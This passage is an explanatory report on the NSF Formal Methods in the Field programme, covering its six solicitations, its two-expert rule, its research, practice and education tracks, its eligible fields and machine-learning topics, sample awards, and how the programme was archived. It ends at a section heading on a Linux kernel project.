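# NSF's Formal Methods in the Field solicitations: tracks, field areas and how they changed

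## What the programme was, and its six calls from first to last

Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) was a grant programme that funded specialists in mathematical proof about computer systems to work with researchers in other parts of computing, such as networking, operating systems and machine learning. It was run by the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds basic research. The first proposals were due in May 2018, and NSF has since archived the programme.

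NSF runs a programme like this through solicitations, or calls, which invite proposals and set the rules for them. Each call has a number that begins with the fiscal year, so NSF 18-536 dates from fiscal 2018. The researcher who answers to NSF for a grant is its principal investigator (PI), and a co-PI shares that responsibility. FMitF's most distinctive rule was that a research team needed at least one PI or co-PI from formal methods and at least one from the field of application.

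### Formal methods, with a small example

Formal methods are techniques based on logic and mathematics for specifying, building and verifying computer systems. Specifying a system means writing down exactly what it must do, and verifying it means proving that it does.

Take a function that computes the absolute value of a whole number x. It returns x if x is zero or more, and −x otherwise. One property it ought to have is:

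for all x, abs(x) ≥ 0

A tester runs the function on a few inputs, say 5, 0 and −7, and gets 5, 0 and 7. A verifier has to show that the property holds for every x the machine can store. A standard 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and the proof splits into two cases. If x is zero or more, the function returns x and the property holds. If x is negative, the function returns −x, which is positive as long as it fits into 32 bits. The only input for which it doesn't fit is −2,147,483,648, because its negative is one more than the largest integer available. In a language such as Java, the result wraps round to −2,147,483,648, so the function returns a negative number and the property is false.

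A million random tests would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting that input, whereas the failed proof leads directly to it. The programmer can then repair the function or add a precondition that x must be greater than −2,147,483,648. With the precondition, the proof succeeds for all 4,294,967,295 remaining inputs without anyone having to run them.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as its model of the machine. Someone who assumed that integers have no size limit would have proved the original function correct, but it would still have failed in use.

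NSF defined formal methods broadly for the programme. Its first call, *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*, listed modelling, specification, design, program analysis, verification, synthesis (generating a program from its specification) and approaches based on programming languages. NSF reworded the list twice, dropping the explicit mention of programming languages in the fourth call and adding implementation, abstraction and optimisation in the sixth. No version of the list would have excluded a mainstream formal-methods researcher.

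### NSF's reasons

NSF began its case for the programme by saying that networks and systems were notoriously hard to design and analyse. It added that critical applications increasingly depended on machine learning for predictions and decisions, and might also need humans "in the loop". As a result, it said, systems were error-prone and lacked critical guarantees of correctness and safety. By the last call, it had added that the consequences were potentially catastrophic.

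NSF put much of the blame on a division between practical and theoretical researchers, who worked largely independently. The practical researchers built many systems without clear design principles, and many of the theorists' formal methods rested on assumptions that matched no realistic system or application, as in the school-arithmetic proof above. NSF argued that fixing either problem required partnerships between the two groups, which often did not exist. Theorists would learn which assumptions fail in practice, and the practical problems would give them reasons to invent new theory. The long-run aim was systems that are "correct by construction", meaning that the design itself guarantees correctness, so nobody has to hunt for errors in the finished product.

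The gap was wider in some areas than in others. In the first call, NSF credited formal methods with successes in hardware, software development, robotics and cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment). FMitF was for areas without an established community of people applying formal methods. In 2018 NSF counted distributed systems, in which many computers work together, as one of those areas, but in the sixth call it listed them among the areas where researchers had already used formal methods.

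As evidence, NSF cited two of its own workshops, which brought together people from universities, industry and government. The first, in 2012, covered future directions for formal methods and their transition to practice. According to NSF's summary, the report, edited by Ranjit Jhala and Rupak Majumdar, concluded that strong, coordinated and strategically chosen priorities in formal methods could change the course of computing for the better. The second, in 2015, covered security. Its report, edited by Stephen Chong and Joshua Guttman, called rigorous formal methods essential to the systematic design of secure systems and recommended both foundational science and more applied engineering.

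These reports support the claim that formal methods deserved investment. At least as NSF summarised them, they give weaker support for a programme built on compulsory pairs of experts. The call also gives no figures on how seldom the two groups collaborated. NSF itself called this a premise, and most people in the area would probably have recognised it.

The idea of pairing owes more to the British computer scientist Robin Milner. In his 1986 inaugural lecture, "Is Computing an Experimental Science?", he put forward what NSF calls a double thesis: that the design of computing systems can properly succeed only with a good grounding in theory, and that the important concepts in a theory "can only emerge through ...". If only the first part were true, theorists might just hand finished theory to engineers. The second part gives the two groups a reason to work together for years, which a research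 grant of up to four years allowed.

Milner's thesis appears in all six calls. The workshops are last mentioned in the third. The fourth is the last to include a claim that FMitF was strongly aligned with two of NSF's "Big Ideas", the agency's long-range investment themes on data and on the future of work.

### The six calls

All six calls have the same title, so this report identifies them by number. In order, they are NSF 18-536, NSF 18-596, NSF 19-613, NSF 20-613, NSF 22-618 and NSF 24-509, and each after the first replaced the one before it.

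Posting dates are harder to establish than deadlines. NSF was advertising the programme by 21 February 2018, when an email announced NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) Program Webinar* (2018) for 2 March. The date for 20-613 comes from HigherGov's *Formal Methods in the Field*, a commercial copy of the record on Grants.gov, the federal site for grant notices. The date for 24-509 is the opening date listed in GrantExec's *Formal Methods in the Field*, on another commercial site. Only the date for 22-618 comes from NSF's own document history.

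Three CISE divisions sponsored every call: Computing and Communication Foundations (CCF), Computer and Network Systems (CNS), and Information and Intelligent Systems (IIS). The Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure (OAC) joined them for two rounds.

| Call | Posted | Proposals due | Sponsors within CISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF 18-536 | Fiscal 2018; webinar notice 21 February 2018 | 8 May 2018 | CCF, CNS, IIS |
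| NSF 18-596 | Fiscal 2018, day not given | 15 January 2019 (target date) | CCF, CNS, IIS, OAC |
| NSF 19-613 | Fiscal 2019, day not given | 22 January 2020 | CCF, CNS, IIS, OAC |
| NSF 20-613 | 30 September 2020 | 16 February 2021; 15 February 2022; 15 February 2023 | CCF, CNS, IIS |
| NSF 22-618 | 21 July 2022 | 15 February 2023 | CCF, CNS, IIS |
| NSF 24-509 | 22 November 2023 | 20 February 2024; 18 February 2025; 17 February 2026 | CCF, CNS, IIS |

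The first three calls each covered a single round. NSF then listed three annual deadlines in 20-613, but in July 2022, before the last of them, it replaced that call with 22-618. The new call kept the deadline of 15 February 2023 and widened the range of eligible fields, so teams already preparing under 20-613 had to switch to the new rules. The six calls set nine separate deadlines, one for each year from 2018 to 2026, with the February 2023 deadline appearing in two calls.

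In the archived text of 20-613, NSF refers applicants to a proposal guide that took effect on 4 October 2021, a year after the posting date, so the agency must have revised the call without changing its number.

The last call, 24-509, again had three deadlines. NSF also set a deadline on the third Tuesday of February "annually thereafter", which reads like a plan for a programme with no end date.

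### How the programme ended

The programme's web page, NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF)*, now has the status "Archived" and does not direct readers to a successor. The archived page for NSF's main computing programmes, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, does direct readers to the current call by number. Archive notices on older FMitF calls lead to 24-509, but the notice on 24-509 says only that the solicitation is archived.

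It is less certain when this happened. The call listed a deadline of 17 February 2026, but HigherGov's copy of the Grants.gov record for 24-509 has an archive date of 7 June 2025, more than eight months earlier. By contrast, the archive date for 20-613 was 17 March 2023, thirty days after its final deadline. The 24-509 record also has a "posted" date of 6 June 2025, one day before its archive date. The call must have first appeared earlier, because two of its deadlines had already passed by then.

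The archive date is so far ahead of the deadline that it is doubtful the 2026 competition took place. The evidence is not conclusive, because the date comes from a commercial copy of the official record and GrantExec still lists 17 February 2026 as the closing date. No NSF statement confirming or cancelling the round has come to light, and no reason for ending the programme appears on NSF's programme page, in the archived call or in HigherGov's record.

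### Where such work can apply now

The nearest open route for formal methods research is NSF's Software and Hardware Foundations (SHF) programme, which predates FMitF's closure and never depended on FMitF. In a 2019 talk, *Formal Methods at the National Science Foundation*, Nina Amla, one of the NSF programme directors named in the first call, described SHF as the core programme supporting such research and FMitF as one of several cross-cutting programmes (Amla, 2019).

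SHF is now one of eleven programmes under a single call, NSF 25-543, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), which was posted on 25 July 2025 and is known as Future Computing Research or Future CoRe. Under this call, SHF covers foundational research in the design, verification, operation, use and evaluation of hardware and software. Future CoRe is not a renamed FMitF. NSF lists three calls that it replaces, covering the CISE core programmes, cyber-physical systems, and smart and connected communities, and the FMitF call, 24-509, is not among them.

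Researchers can still propose projects that join formal methods to another field. They begin the title with the acronym of the most relevant programme, followed by any others. A proposal on verifying learned systems might begin "SHF: RI:", where RI stands for Robust Intelligence, the programme for intelligent systems. Programme officers then consider whether to review the proposal jointly. But the call does not require a verification expert to bring in a partner from the other field. NSF also dropped the collaboration plan that the CISE core programmes had required, which was separate from FMitF's own collaboration plan. Teams may still form where the research needs them, and they will compete with every other kind of proposal in the programme.

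Future CoRe takes proposals at any time, with target dates each September and February for the next round of review. It was still the current call in early September 2026, according to *NSF's Biggest AI Funding Door Closes September 10* (2026), an article from the grants company Granted. Applicants should check that this still holds, because NSF released 12 funding notices for foundational research across the sciences and engineering on 17 August 2026, and one of them may supersede the Future CoRe solicitation, NSF 25-543.

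NSF is moving towards fewer and broader calls. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), writing as acting head of NSF, said the agency was consolidating and simplifying its funding opportunities. NSF had already announced a reorganisation of CISE in December 2025. Both announcements came well after the archive date in HigherGov's record, and neither is evidence of why FMitF closed.

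## The two-expert rule and the research track

The first FMitF call, NSF 18-536, applied the two-expert rule to every proposal. At least one PI or co-PI had to be an expert in formal methods, and at least one in an eligible field, such as computer networks or machine learning. Either expert could be the lead PI. NSF also asked for a plan describing the PIs' "distinct expertise" and how they would work together, which suggests that the experts had to be two different people, although the call did not say so outright.

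The rule covered the whole programme for only one round. NSF split the programme into tracks in the second call, NSF 18-596. From then on, Track I, the research track, needed both experts, but Track II (for turning existing tools into systems that people use) and Track III (for course material, added in the last call) did not. NSF loosened the rule in the fifth call, NSF 22-618, to let the field expert come from any other area of computing.

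### Who counted as a formal-methods expert

NSF defined formal methods and left applicants to show that a member of their team worked in the area. It set no test of expertise, such as a required degree or publication record.

NSF defined formal methods as "principled approaches based on mathematics and logic", followed by a list of activities that it reworded twice. When NSF took programming languages off the list in the fourth call, NSF 20-613, it also dropped the word "including", so the examples became a complete list. Read strictly, the new definition was narrower, but a researcher who designs programming languages that rule out certain bugs could still have called the work design or verification.

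The activities NSF added in its last call, NSF 24-509, widened the definition. Under the fourth call, someone building compilers that make programs faster and provably preserve their meaning would have had to present the work as verification, whereas the last call counted implementation and optimisation in their own right.

### Who could be a PI, and on how many proposals

PIs had to work for a US university or college, or for a US non-profit such as an independent research laboratory. NSF's first call required a primary, full-time, paid post in research or teaching, which excluded company staff only by implication. The second call explicitly excluded company staff, even if they also held a university post.

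In the third call, NSF 19-613, NSF now accepted either a tenured or tenure-track position or a primary full-time post, and it dropped the wording about second posts. It still excluded anyone whose primary appointment was at a company. A tenured professor with a part-time company job could apply, but a company engineer who taught one course a year could not.

This restriction was awkward for a programme about practical systems, because many of the people who run the largest networks and storage systems work for companies. They could advise a project or supply a system to test, but could not be its field expert.

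NSF also limited how many proposals one person could join as PI, co-PI or other senior staff. The limit was one in the first call, two in the next four and three in the last. It rose only because NSF added tracks, and the limit within the research track was always one. If someone exceeded a limit, NSF accepted only the proposal that arrived first. Together with the pairing rule, the research-track limit meant that a round could never have more eligible research proposals than formal-methods experts willing to apply.

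The fourth call had three annual deadlines, and its wording could be read as limiting each person to one research proposal across all three years. NSF resolved this ambiguity in the last call by applying the limit to each deadline separately.

### What a research team had to submit

The main evidence that a team met the rule was its collaboration plan, a separate document of up to three pages from the lead institution. It had to cover:

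- the distinct expertise of each PI;
- how the team would work together to advance knowledge in both formal methods and the field;
- clear measures of success for each side, and a plan for evaluating them.

NSF strongly encouraged the PIs to supervise students and postdoctoral researchers jointly. If the plan was missing, NSF returned the proposal without review.

The project description, the main part of the proposal, could run to 15 pages from the second call on. In the first call, NSF left the length to its general proposal guide. The description had to include a section titled "Contributions to Formal Methods and the Field", which set out the team's fundamental contributions to both and, where appropriate, a plan for a proof of concept in the field. The section also had to explain how the team would evaluate its results, including how widely they would apply, their trade-offs and their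 limitations.

Applicants also had to name their field in the project summary. For the first four calls they chose one or more keywords from NSF's list of fields, and from the fifth call on they chose their own keywords.

### What was out of scope

NSF wanted theories and methods that would be useful beyond a single problem. It excluded four kinds of research project:

- **One-sided work.** The project would make strong advances mainly in formal methods or mainly in the field.
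- **Existing methods with no new theory.** The project would apply known techniques without any theoretical advance that drew on the particular features of the field.
- **Theory without a realistic problem.** The project had no strong connection to the field, or did not address a realistic problem there.
- **Defence against specific attacks.** From the second call on, a project could include security as part of a broader effort to make a system correct and reliable. It could not focus on particular vulnerabilities or attacks.

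In the first three calls, NSF said it would return any out-of-scope research proposal without review. The fourth and later calls omit that sentence, though NSF may still have had the power to return such proposals under its general rules.

The last call also sought "advances" on both sides, where NSF had previously sought "strong advances". It still expected fundamental contributions to both, so the standard probably did not change much.

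### How reviewers judged the proposals

NSF usually sent each proposal to between three and ten outside experts. They applied the two criteria that NSF uses for all its grants: intellectual merit, which is the potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which is the potential to benefit society. For research proposals there were three more:

1. How far does the proposal address one or more of the field areas?
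2. How likely is it to make fundamental contributions to both formal methods and the field?
3. How far does the collaboration plan meet the requirements in the call?

The first criterion mattered much less in the fifth call, when NSF opened the programme to all of computing. The second was the hardest to meet, because an excellent result on one side could not make up for a routine one on the other.

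### An invented example

Suppose a proof expert and a distributed-systems researcher, both full-time professors at US universities, apply to the research track under the third call, NSF 19-613. They want to verify a protocol that stores every file on five servers.

To save a new version of a file, the protocol waits until three of the five servers confirm that they have it. To read the file, it queries three servers and takes the newest version it finds. Since 3 + 3 is more than 5, any three servers that answer a read include at least one that confirmed the save. The reader therefore always gets the latest saved version, even if two servers are down.

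This argument assumes that servers never lose data they have confirmed as saved. A real server may confirm a save while the data is still in its memory, and then lose it in a power cut. If that server is the only one the two groups have in common, the reader gets an old version. The team proposes a new logic for reasoning about what survives a power cut and a redesigned protocol that stays correct with fewer slow writes to disk.

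The proposal passes each test:

- **People.** One PI works in formal methods and the other in distributed systems, which was an eligible field. Neither is on another research proposal.
- **Keyword.** The project summary lists "distributed/operating systems".
- **Collaboration plan.** The systems researcher will collect data on real disk failures, and the proof expert will build the logic around them. They will supervise two students together. Success in formal methods means a computer-checked proof that covers power cuts, and success in the field means a prototype that saves files 20% faster than the old protocol.
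- **Contributions section.** The team explains that the logic would also work for databases and file systems, and describes how it will test the prototype. It admits that the proof will not cover disks that silently corrupt data.
- **Scope.** The theory is new, it depends on how disks behave, and the problem is realistic.

Changing any one of these features is enough to sink the proposal:

| Change to the proposal | Why it fails | Result under NSF 19-613 |
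|---|---|---|
| A second proof expert replaces the systems researcher | No field expert | Ineligible |
| The systems researcher works mainly for a cloud company | Company staff cannot be PIs | Ineligible |
| The proof expert is on a research proposal that NSF received earlier | One research proposal per person | NSF accepts only the earlier one |
| The team leaves out the collaboration plan | Missing document | Returned without review |
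| The team checks the old protocol with an existing tool | No new theory | Out of scope, returned without review |
| The logic covers only imaginary disks that never lose data | No realistic problem | Out of scope, returned without review |
| The logic is new, but the protocol serves only as a test case and nobody learns anything about storage | Advances mainly on one side | Out of scope, returned without review |
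| The only aim is to block one known attack on the servers | Work on a specific attack | Out of scope, returned without review |

NSF staff could spot a missing plan or a company job in minutes, but applying the scope rules took much more judgement. A team can nearly always describe something in its proof as new, and it takes an expert to tell whether the novelty matters.

### What happened after the award

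Under the rule, each funded project had a named expert on each side, and the two had at least agreed on a plan and on what would count as success. But reviewers could judge only the plan, because the collaboration had not yet begun. Two researchers could have written a convincing plan, divided the money and then worked separately.

NSF had few ways to detect this. All six calls included only NSF's standard reporting requirements, and none specified what would happen if a team missed its own measures of success. The budget instructions did not reserve a minimum share of the money for either side.

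Attending programme meetings was the only duty that continued to apply to both experts. NSF planned the first meeting for 2020 and told applicants to budget for both kinds of PI and their students to take part. From the second call on, it required at least one PI of each kind from every research project to attend. In the fourth call, NSF planned meetings for 2021 and 2023 and required attendance at one of them. In the last call, it promised a meeting every year, virtual or in person, and required both kinds of PI to attend each one.

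The meetings seem to have been less frequent than NSF planned. The University of Iowa's *Formal Methods in the Field PI Meeting* (2024), the web page for the meeting in Iowa City on 12 and 13 November 2024, lists only one earlier meeting, in November 2022. According to NSF's *Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) PI Meeting*, the aims in 2022 were to learn about other projects, exchange ideas and identify the next steps towards wider use of formal methods, but did not include checking how the pairs were getting on.

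The best account of how investigators saw the programme is *2024 NSF Formal Methods in the Field PI Meeting Breakout Sessions Summary* (Kosaian, Morris and Tinelli, 2025), which the meeting's organisers wrote using notes from each discussion group. Some participants in the groups on systems and security asked how best to balance "FM contributions" and "field contributions" in a proposal. NSF had been asking for both since 2018, so the requirement was evidently still hard to interpret after six years.

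The two groups on networks largely agreed that formal methods could be valuable for networking and that FMitF funding had helped connect the two communities, though they still saw them as somewhat separate. There was also some doubt about whether networking researchers were interested in formal methods. Kosaian and colleagues noted that one of the two groups had no core people from networking.

That is notable for a programme built on pairs, but it is weak evidence about the projects themselves. Networking researchers may have been in the other group or in a different session, and a PI who missed a discussion may still have worked closely with a partner outside the meeting. The groups on artificial intelligence found it difficult to learn both that subject and formal methods, which is a reason to pair experts. One group suggested that experts from the two sides could teach courses together,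 and wondered whether FMitF would pay for it.

The organisers of the 2024 meeting also set aside 75 minutes for short talks in which "aspiring PIs" presented project ideas and listed the collaborators they needed. Sherman (2024), of Boise State University, wanted to teach formal methods to students of scientific computing, and sought both developers of scientific software and specialists in verifying it. Nguyen (2024), of the University of Dayton, sought experts both in real-time verification and theorem proving and in robotics and mobile applications.

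These slides suggest that the programme was prompting people to look for partners they did not already have, which was what NSF had hoped for. They don't show how many found one, or how long any partnership lasted. A better test would count the papers each pair of experts wrote together and the students they jointly supervised, including after the grant ended. NSF does not appear to have published such a count.

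## Which fields were eligible, and the place of machine learning

In the first call, NSF limited the field side of each partnership to four areas: computer networks, cyber-human systems (in which people and computers work closely together), machine learning, and operating/distributed systems. NSF changed the list in each of the next three calls but never removed or renamed machine learning.

| Call | Eligible fields | Other fields |
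|---|---|---|
| NSF 18-536 | Computer networks; cyber-human systems; machine learning; operating/distributed systems | Returned without review |
| NSF 18-596 | The same four, plus hybrid/dynamical systems | Returned without review |
| NSF 19-613 | Five: embedded systems replaces hybrid/dynamical systems | Returned without review |
| NSF 20-613 | The same five, with cyber-human systems renamed human-centered computing | Possible, with a "strong case" |
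| NSF 22-618 | Any area of computing without an established formal-methods community; the five fields remain priorities | Eligible, with a "strong case" |
| NSF 24-509 | Any area of computing that would benefit from formal methods; no priority fields | Eligible, with a weaker version of the "strong case" |

From the second call on, the list applied only to Track I, the research track.

The first call had four fields. NSF added embedded systems in the third call and first used the name "human-centered computing" in the fourth. In its last two calls, 22-618 and 24-509, NSF incorrectly wrote that the programme "initially" had five fields, including these two.

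The mistake probably came from copying. In the first call, NSF wrote, "Initially the program will limit the field to these four areas". It kept most of that sentence in the next three calls, updating the list each time, and then put it into the past tense in 22-618 with the list from 20-613. In 24-509, NSF also presented the opening to all of computing as new, although it had already made most of that change in 22-618.

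### What each field covered

In the first four calls, NSF described each field in a paragraph. For computer networks, it wanted "high-confidence networks" as technologies such as software-defined networking, in which central programs control traffic, were making networks more complex. A project could work on one or more network layers, from the physical link up, and would ideally prove something about the end-to-end service.

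For operating systems, NSF asked for proofs that hold when several programs run at once and share memory. For distributed systems, it asked for proofs that account for storage and computation spread over many machines. It stressed modularity in both, because nobody can reason about an entire operating system at once.

The cyber-human systems field covered crowdsourcing, citizen science, safety-critical interfaces, recommender systems and tutoring software. Researchers had to allow for differences in people's abilities, behaviour and motivation. NSF also suggested reasoning formally about "social benefit", which is hard to express as a formula. NSF renamed the field in 20-613 but left the description almost unchanged, so eligibility changed little.

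A thermostat is a simple hybrid system. The heater is either on or off, while the temperature changes continuously and follows a differential equation. In 18-596, NSF asked for methods that combine discrete and continuous mathematics to show that such systems are safe, stable and robust. The solicitation also mentioned classical control problems, such as designing the controller automatically.

When embedded systems took this place on the list in 19-613, NSF focused more on the software and digital hardware inside the device. These had to meet requirements set by their surroundings, often in real time, and keep working despite unpredictable network traffic and malicious interference. The thermostat would have fitted either description, but the second left out the classical control problems, so it would have appealed less to a control theorist with little interest in software.

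### The test behind the list

NSF defined the field as areas of computing that "currently do not benefit from having established communities" developing and applying formal methods. Each area on NSF's list also had to stand to benefit directly from these methods. NSF never specified what made a community established, such as a number of researchers or a regular conference. This mattered little at first because NSF drew up the list itself, so applicants in a listed field did not have to prove that it qualified.

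The list did not follow the test very closely. In the introduction to every call, NSF named cyber-physical systems as an area where people had already used formal methods. Yet in the second and third calls, it added hybrid systems and embedded systems to the list, and both overlap heavily with cyber-physical systems.

Some of the original fields also had more formal-methods research than the definition suggests. In the 2019 talk on NSF's formal-methods funding, Amla listed a grant to Tatlock for verifying implementations of distributed systems and one to Barrett for certifiable verification of large neural networks, neither of them from FMitF. NSF probably meant fields where formal methods were still unusual, even if a few groups had already made progress with them.

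Any such judgement would also have gone out of date, since a field with no community in 2018 might well have had one by 2023. An FMitF grant of $99,830 paid for a formal-methods bootcamp in 2020, and its abstract, reposted as Trea's *Formal Methods in the Field Bootcamp*, described formal tools as rapidly gaining in scale and maturity.

The fourth call, 20-613, was the first to let applicants argue for a field that was not on NSF's list. They had to make "a strong case" that the field did not currently benefit from formal methods and would be a strong candidate for the list. But research teams still needed an expert in one of the five named fields and had to choose at least one of five keywords. Taken literally, this meant that a team proposing an unlisted field also needed an expert in a listed one.

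NSF may have added the "strong case" clause after first publishing the call. The revision notes mention only the new deadlines and the renamed field, and HigherGov lists the record as version 4, last updated in June 2022. A late addition would explain why the rules conflict, but it would also mean that applicants in at least one round did not have this option.

In solicitation 22-618, NSF asked all proposals to make a strong case for why formal methods were appropriate for the field and why the field did not currently benefit from them. Later in the solicitation, it kept the older wording, which asked for a case only from fields "not listed above". A machine-learning team could not be sure whether it had to argue that machine learning did not yet benefit from formal methods, so the safe course was to include the argument.

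The two points were also hard to show together. The best evidence that formal methods suit a field is their successful use there, but every success makes it harder to claim that the field does not benefit from them. NSF removed this difficulty in 24-509 by dropping the second point, so applicants had only to show that formal methods were appropriate. Distributed systems could therefore remain eligible even though NSF now named them as an area where researchers had used formal methods.

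### A database project under each call

Databases were never on the list, so they are an example of how these changes affected an unlisted field. Suppose a proof expert and a database researcher want to verify a query optimiser, the part of a database system that rewrites a request into a faster one with the same answer. If a user requests all orders from French customers, a slow system matches every customer to their orders and then discards the customers who aren't French. The optimiser discards those customers first. The team wants to prove that such rewrites give the same answer for any set of tables.

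The database runs on one computer, and the proposal meets all of the programme's other rules.

| Call | Eligible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| NSF 18-536, 18-596 and 19-613 | No | Databases are not on the list, so NSF returns the proposal without review |
| NSF 20-613 | Doubtful | The team can make a strong case for databases, but neither expert works in a listed field and none of the keywords fits |
| NSF 22-618 | Yes, with a strong case on both points | The team must show that formal methods suit databases and that the field does not already benefit from them |
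| NSF 24-509 | Yes, with a strong case on one point | The team need only show that formal methods suit databases |

Under 22-618, the team would have had to describe earlier research carefully, because a long list of verified databases would have helped on the first point but hurt on the second.

NSF's description of distributed systems mentioned decentralised data storage, so a project on a database spread over many machines could have applied under all six calls, provided that its database researcher was also an expert in distributed systems. The closed list was therefore less restrictive for teams that could describe their work as part of a listed field.

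One award suggests how broadly those terms could be read. In July 2020, while the list of fields was still closed, UC Riverside's *CSE professors awarded NSF Formal Methods in the Field grant* (2020) announced funding for work on programmable microfluidic chips, which move tiny amounts of liquid. The team was two computer scientists, Manu Sridharan and Philip Brisk, and a bioengineer, William Grover. The project would fit most naturally under embedded systems, but the announcement does not name the track, and a Track II project would not have needed a listed field.

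### What NSF wanted from machine learning

NSF wrote that machine learning algorithms and their applications are so complex that it is hard to ensure they are correct. It then suggested several kinds of research.

The first was to use new formal methods to "characterize boundaries of behavior", which means proving limits on what a learned system can do. A very small neural network shows what this involves. It takes two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes:

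h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

output = h₁ + h₂

The output is the gap between a and b, so it can never be more than 1. A fast way to look for a limit is to track the range of each quantity separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the real limit of 1, because h₁ and h₂ can never both be large.

A slower method splits the proof into cases. If a is at least as large as b, then h₂ is 0 and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, then h₁ is 0 and the output is b − a, which is also at most 1. This proves the limit for every input. But each such unit may need two cases, so a network with 100 of them could need up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Much of the difficulty in verifying neural networks is finding limits tight enough to be useful without checking every case.

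NSF's second suggestion was new programming languages and compilers to make machine learning more robust. For example, a compiler might guarantee that a model still makes the same decisions after being converted to the less precise arithmetic of a cheap chip.

Verification came next, with the aim of assuring safety, correctness and fairness. One simple fairness property for a model f that decides on loans is:

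for all applicants x and y who differ only in sex, f(x) = f(y)

A verifier can try to prove this for every possible pair of applicants, including pairs that never occur in the data. But a model that ignores sex would satisfy the property even if it penalised a job held mostly by women.

NSF's last suggestion was to combine machine learning with program synthesis. A learned model can guide the search for a program when there are far too many candidates to try them all. Synthesis can also turn what a model has learned into a short program that people can read and check.

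NSF kept the substance of this description in the second and third calls. The only substantive change came in the fourth, where NSF wrote that it was hard to ensure "and in some cases even characterize" correctness. The addition concerns the first step of any proof, stating what counts as correct. A programmer can write down exactly what an absolute-value function should return, but nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. Without such a formula, a verifier can prove only narrower properties, such as that a slight change in brightness never alters the answer.

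NSF dropped all the field descriptions from 22-618, although machine learning was still one of the five priority fields. The last call, 24-509, had neither a description nor a list of priorities. NSF mentioned machine learning there only when recounting the old list and warning that critical applications increasingly depended on it. Machine-learning projects were as eligible as before, but applicants knew less about what NSF hoped to see.

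### Machine-learning awards

Amla's talk included two early projects. The first, under Millstein, was "Opening Up the Black Box of Probabilistic Program Inference" (award 1837129). A probabilistic program describes a situation involving chance, and inference means working out how likely each result is. The project was to develop inference algorithms that borrow from model checking, which systematically explores what a system can do, and from model counting, which counts the ways to make a logical formula true.

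Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two independent sensors fires, and the sensors fire with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. Both fire with probability 0.02, only the first with probability 0.08, and only the second with probability 0.18. The alarm sounds with probability 0.28, the sum of these three. A realistic program has far too many combinations to list, and model counters use the structure of the formula to avoid going through them one by one. This project aimed to improve inference, so it belongs to the part of NSF's description about improving machine learning with formal techniques.

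D'Antoni's project, "Formal Methods for Explainable Machine Learning" (award 1918211), was closer to program synthesis. According to Amla, it aimed to automatically construct simple, human-readable programs that explain a model or its decisions. The project must have been proposed to the second call, because its full title includes "Track I", which did not exist in the first call, and Amla spoke before the third call's deadline.

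A later grant dealt directly with neural network verification. UC Santa Barbara's *Bultan and Ding* (2021) reports that Tevfik Bultan and Yufei Ding received $750,000 over four years for "Scalable and Quantitative Verification for Neural Network Analysis and Design". The university does not name the NSF programme, but FMitF is the likely source because the amount and duration match the maximum for a Track I project at the time.

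Quantitative verification measures what proportion of inputs in a given range make the network fail, whereas ordinary verification checks only whether any do. Testing a random sample gives a quick estimate. If 10,000 random inputs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. This is not a proof, however, and an exact count soon becomes impractical as networks grow. Bultan and Ding proposed a framework for developing dependable and safe networks, which would need some way to handle this trade-off between speed and certainty.

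Another Track I project extended the proof to the hardware. OpenGrants' *Synthesis and Verification of In-Memory Computing Systems using Formal Methods* describes a collaboration to build neural networks inside a computer's memory and prove them correct. This design saves the time and energy needed to move data to a separate processor. Some of the circuits are analogue, which makes the proof harder because small electrical errors can make the physical network behave differently from the mathematical one. The team combined expertise in formal methods, machine learning, computer-aided design and chip fabrication, while NSF required only two kinds of expert.

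These projects covered most of the topics in NSF's description, but they are too few to show how much of the programme went to machine learning. Amla's talk gives a slightly broader view, naming ten FMitF projects from the first two rounds: three on networking, three on operating and distributed systems, two on machine learning, one on security and one on cyber-physical systems. None appears under human-computer interaction, although cyber-human systems were eligible in both rounds. But Amla chose the projects as examples and sorted them by research topic, so the counts don't show each field's share of the awards.

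NSF has also funded formal methods in machine learning outside FMitF. The third project that Amla listed under artificial intelligence and machine learning was Dwyer's, on designing neural networks that are easier to verify. It was funded by SHF, the core programme still open to such work.

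## The practice and education tracks, and what each track paid

NSF created Track II, called Transition to Practice, in its second call, NSF 18-596, and added Track III, for education, in its last, NSF 24-509. Both were small. If every project had received the maximum, Track I would have accounted for 90% of the money under 18-596 and about 85% under 24-509.

### Track II: from prototype to working tool

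Research prototypes often work only for the people who built them. Track II funded work to make such tools robust and extensible, and to deploy them in "an operational environment". NSF's description of the track hardly changed over five solicitations, apart from the funding amounts.

The project description could run to seven pages, less than half the research limit. It had to include:

- a project plan with the major tasks and the milestones for developing the system;
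- a plan for evaluating the working system;
- a target group of users, or an organisation, that would adopt the tool early.

NSF also strongly encouraged teams to work with industry. Company staff could not be PIs on any track, so a company would usually take part as the early adopter or as an adviser. In the last call, NSF asked each outside organisation named as a collaborator for a letter stating what the collaboration would involve. It banned letters that mainly expressed enthusiasm and said it would tell reviewers to ignore them.

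Reviewers applied NSF's two general criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and three more for this track:

1. How well does the project plan cover the development milestones and the evaluation of the working system?
2. How clearly does the proposal identify an early adopter?
3. Does the team's make-up and track record show skill in developing systems as well as technical expertise?

None of the three requires new theory. Projects that only applied existing methods were out of scope for Track I but normal for Track II. In the invented storage project from the research track, the team might finish its logic for power cuts and build a proof checker that only its two students can run. A Track II grant could then pay for documentation, an installer and support for a storage company's own code. The proof expert could apply alone, since the two-expert rule did not cover this track. The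 project would succeed if the company's engineers kept using the checker, even if nobody proved a new theorem.

NSF's general criteria suited this kind of work less well because every proposal had to show intellectual merit. A team with a useful tool still had to explain what anyone would learn from deploying it.

With FMitF archived, such a team could look at NSF's Translation to Practice programme, which lists proposal deadlines of 17 November 2026 and 18 May 2027. Despite the similar name, it is much broader and open to all areas of science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

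### A Track II project: checking the Linux kernel's own checker

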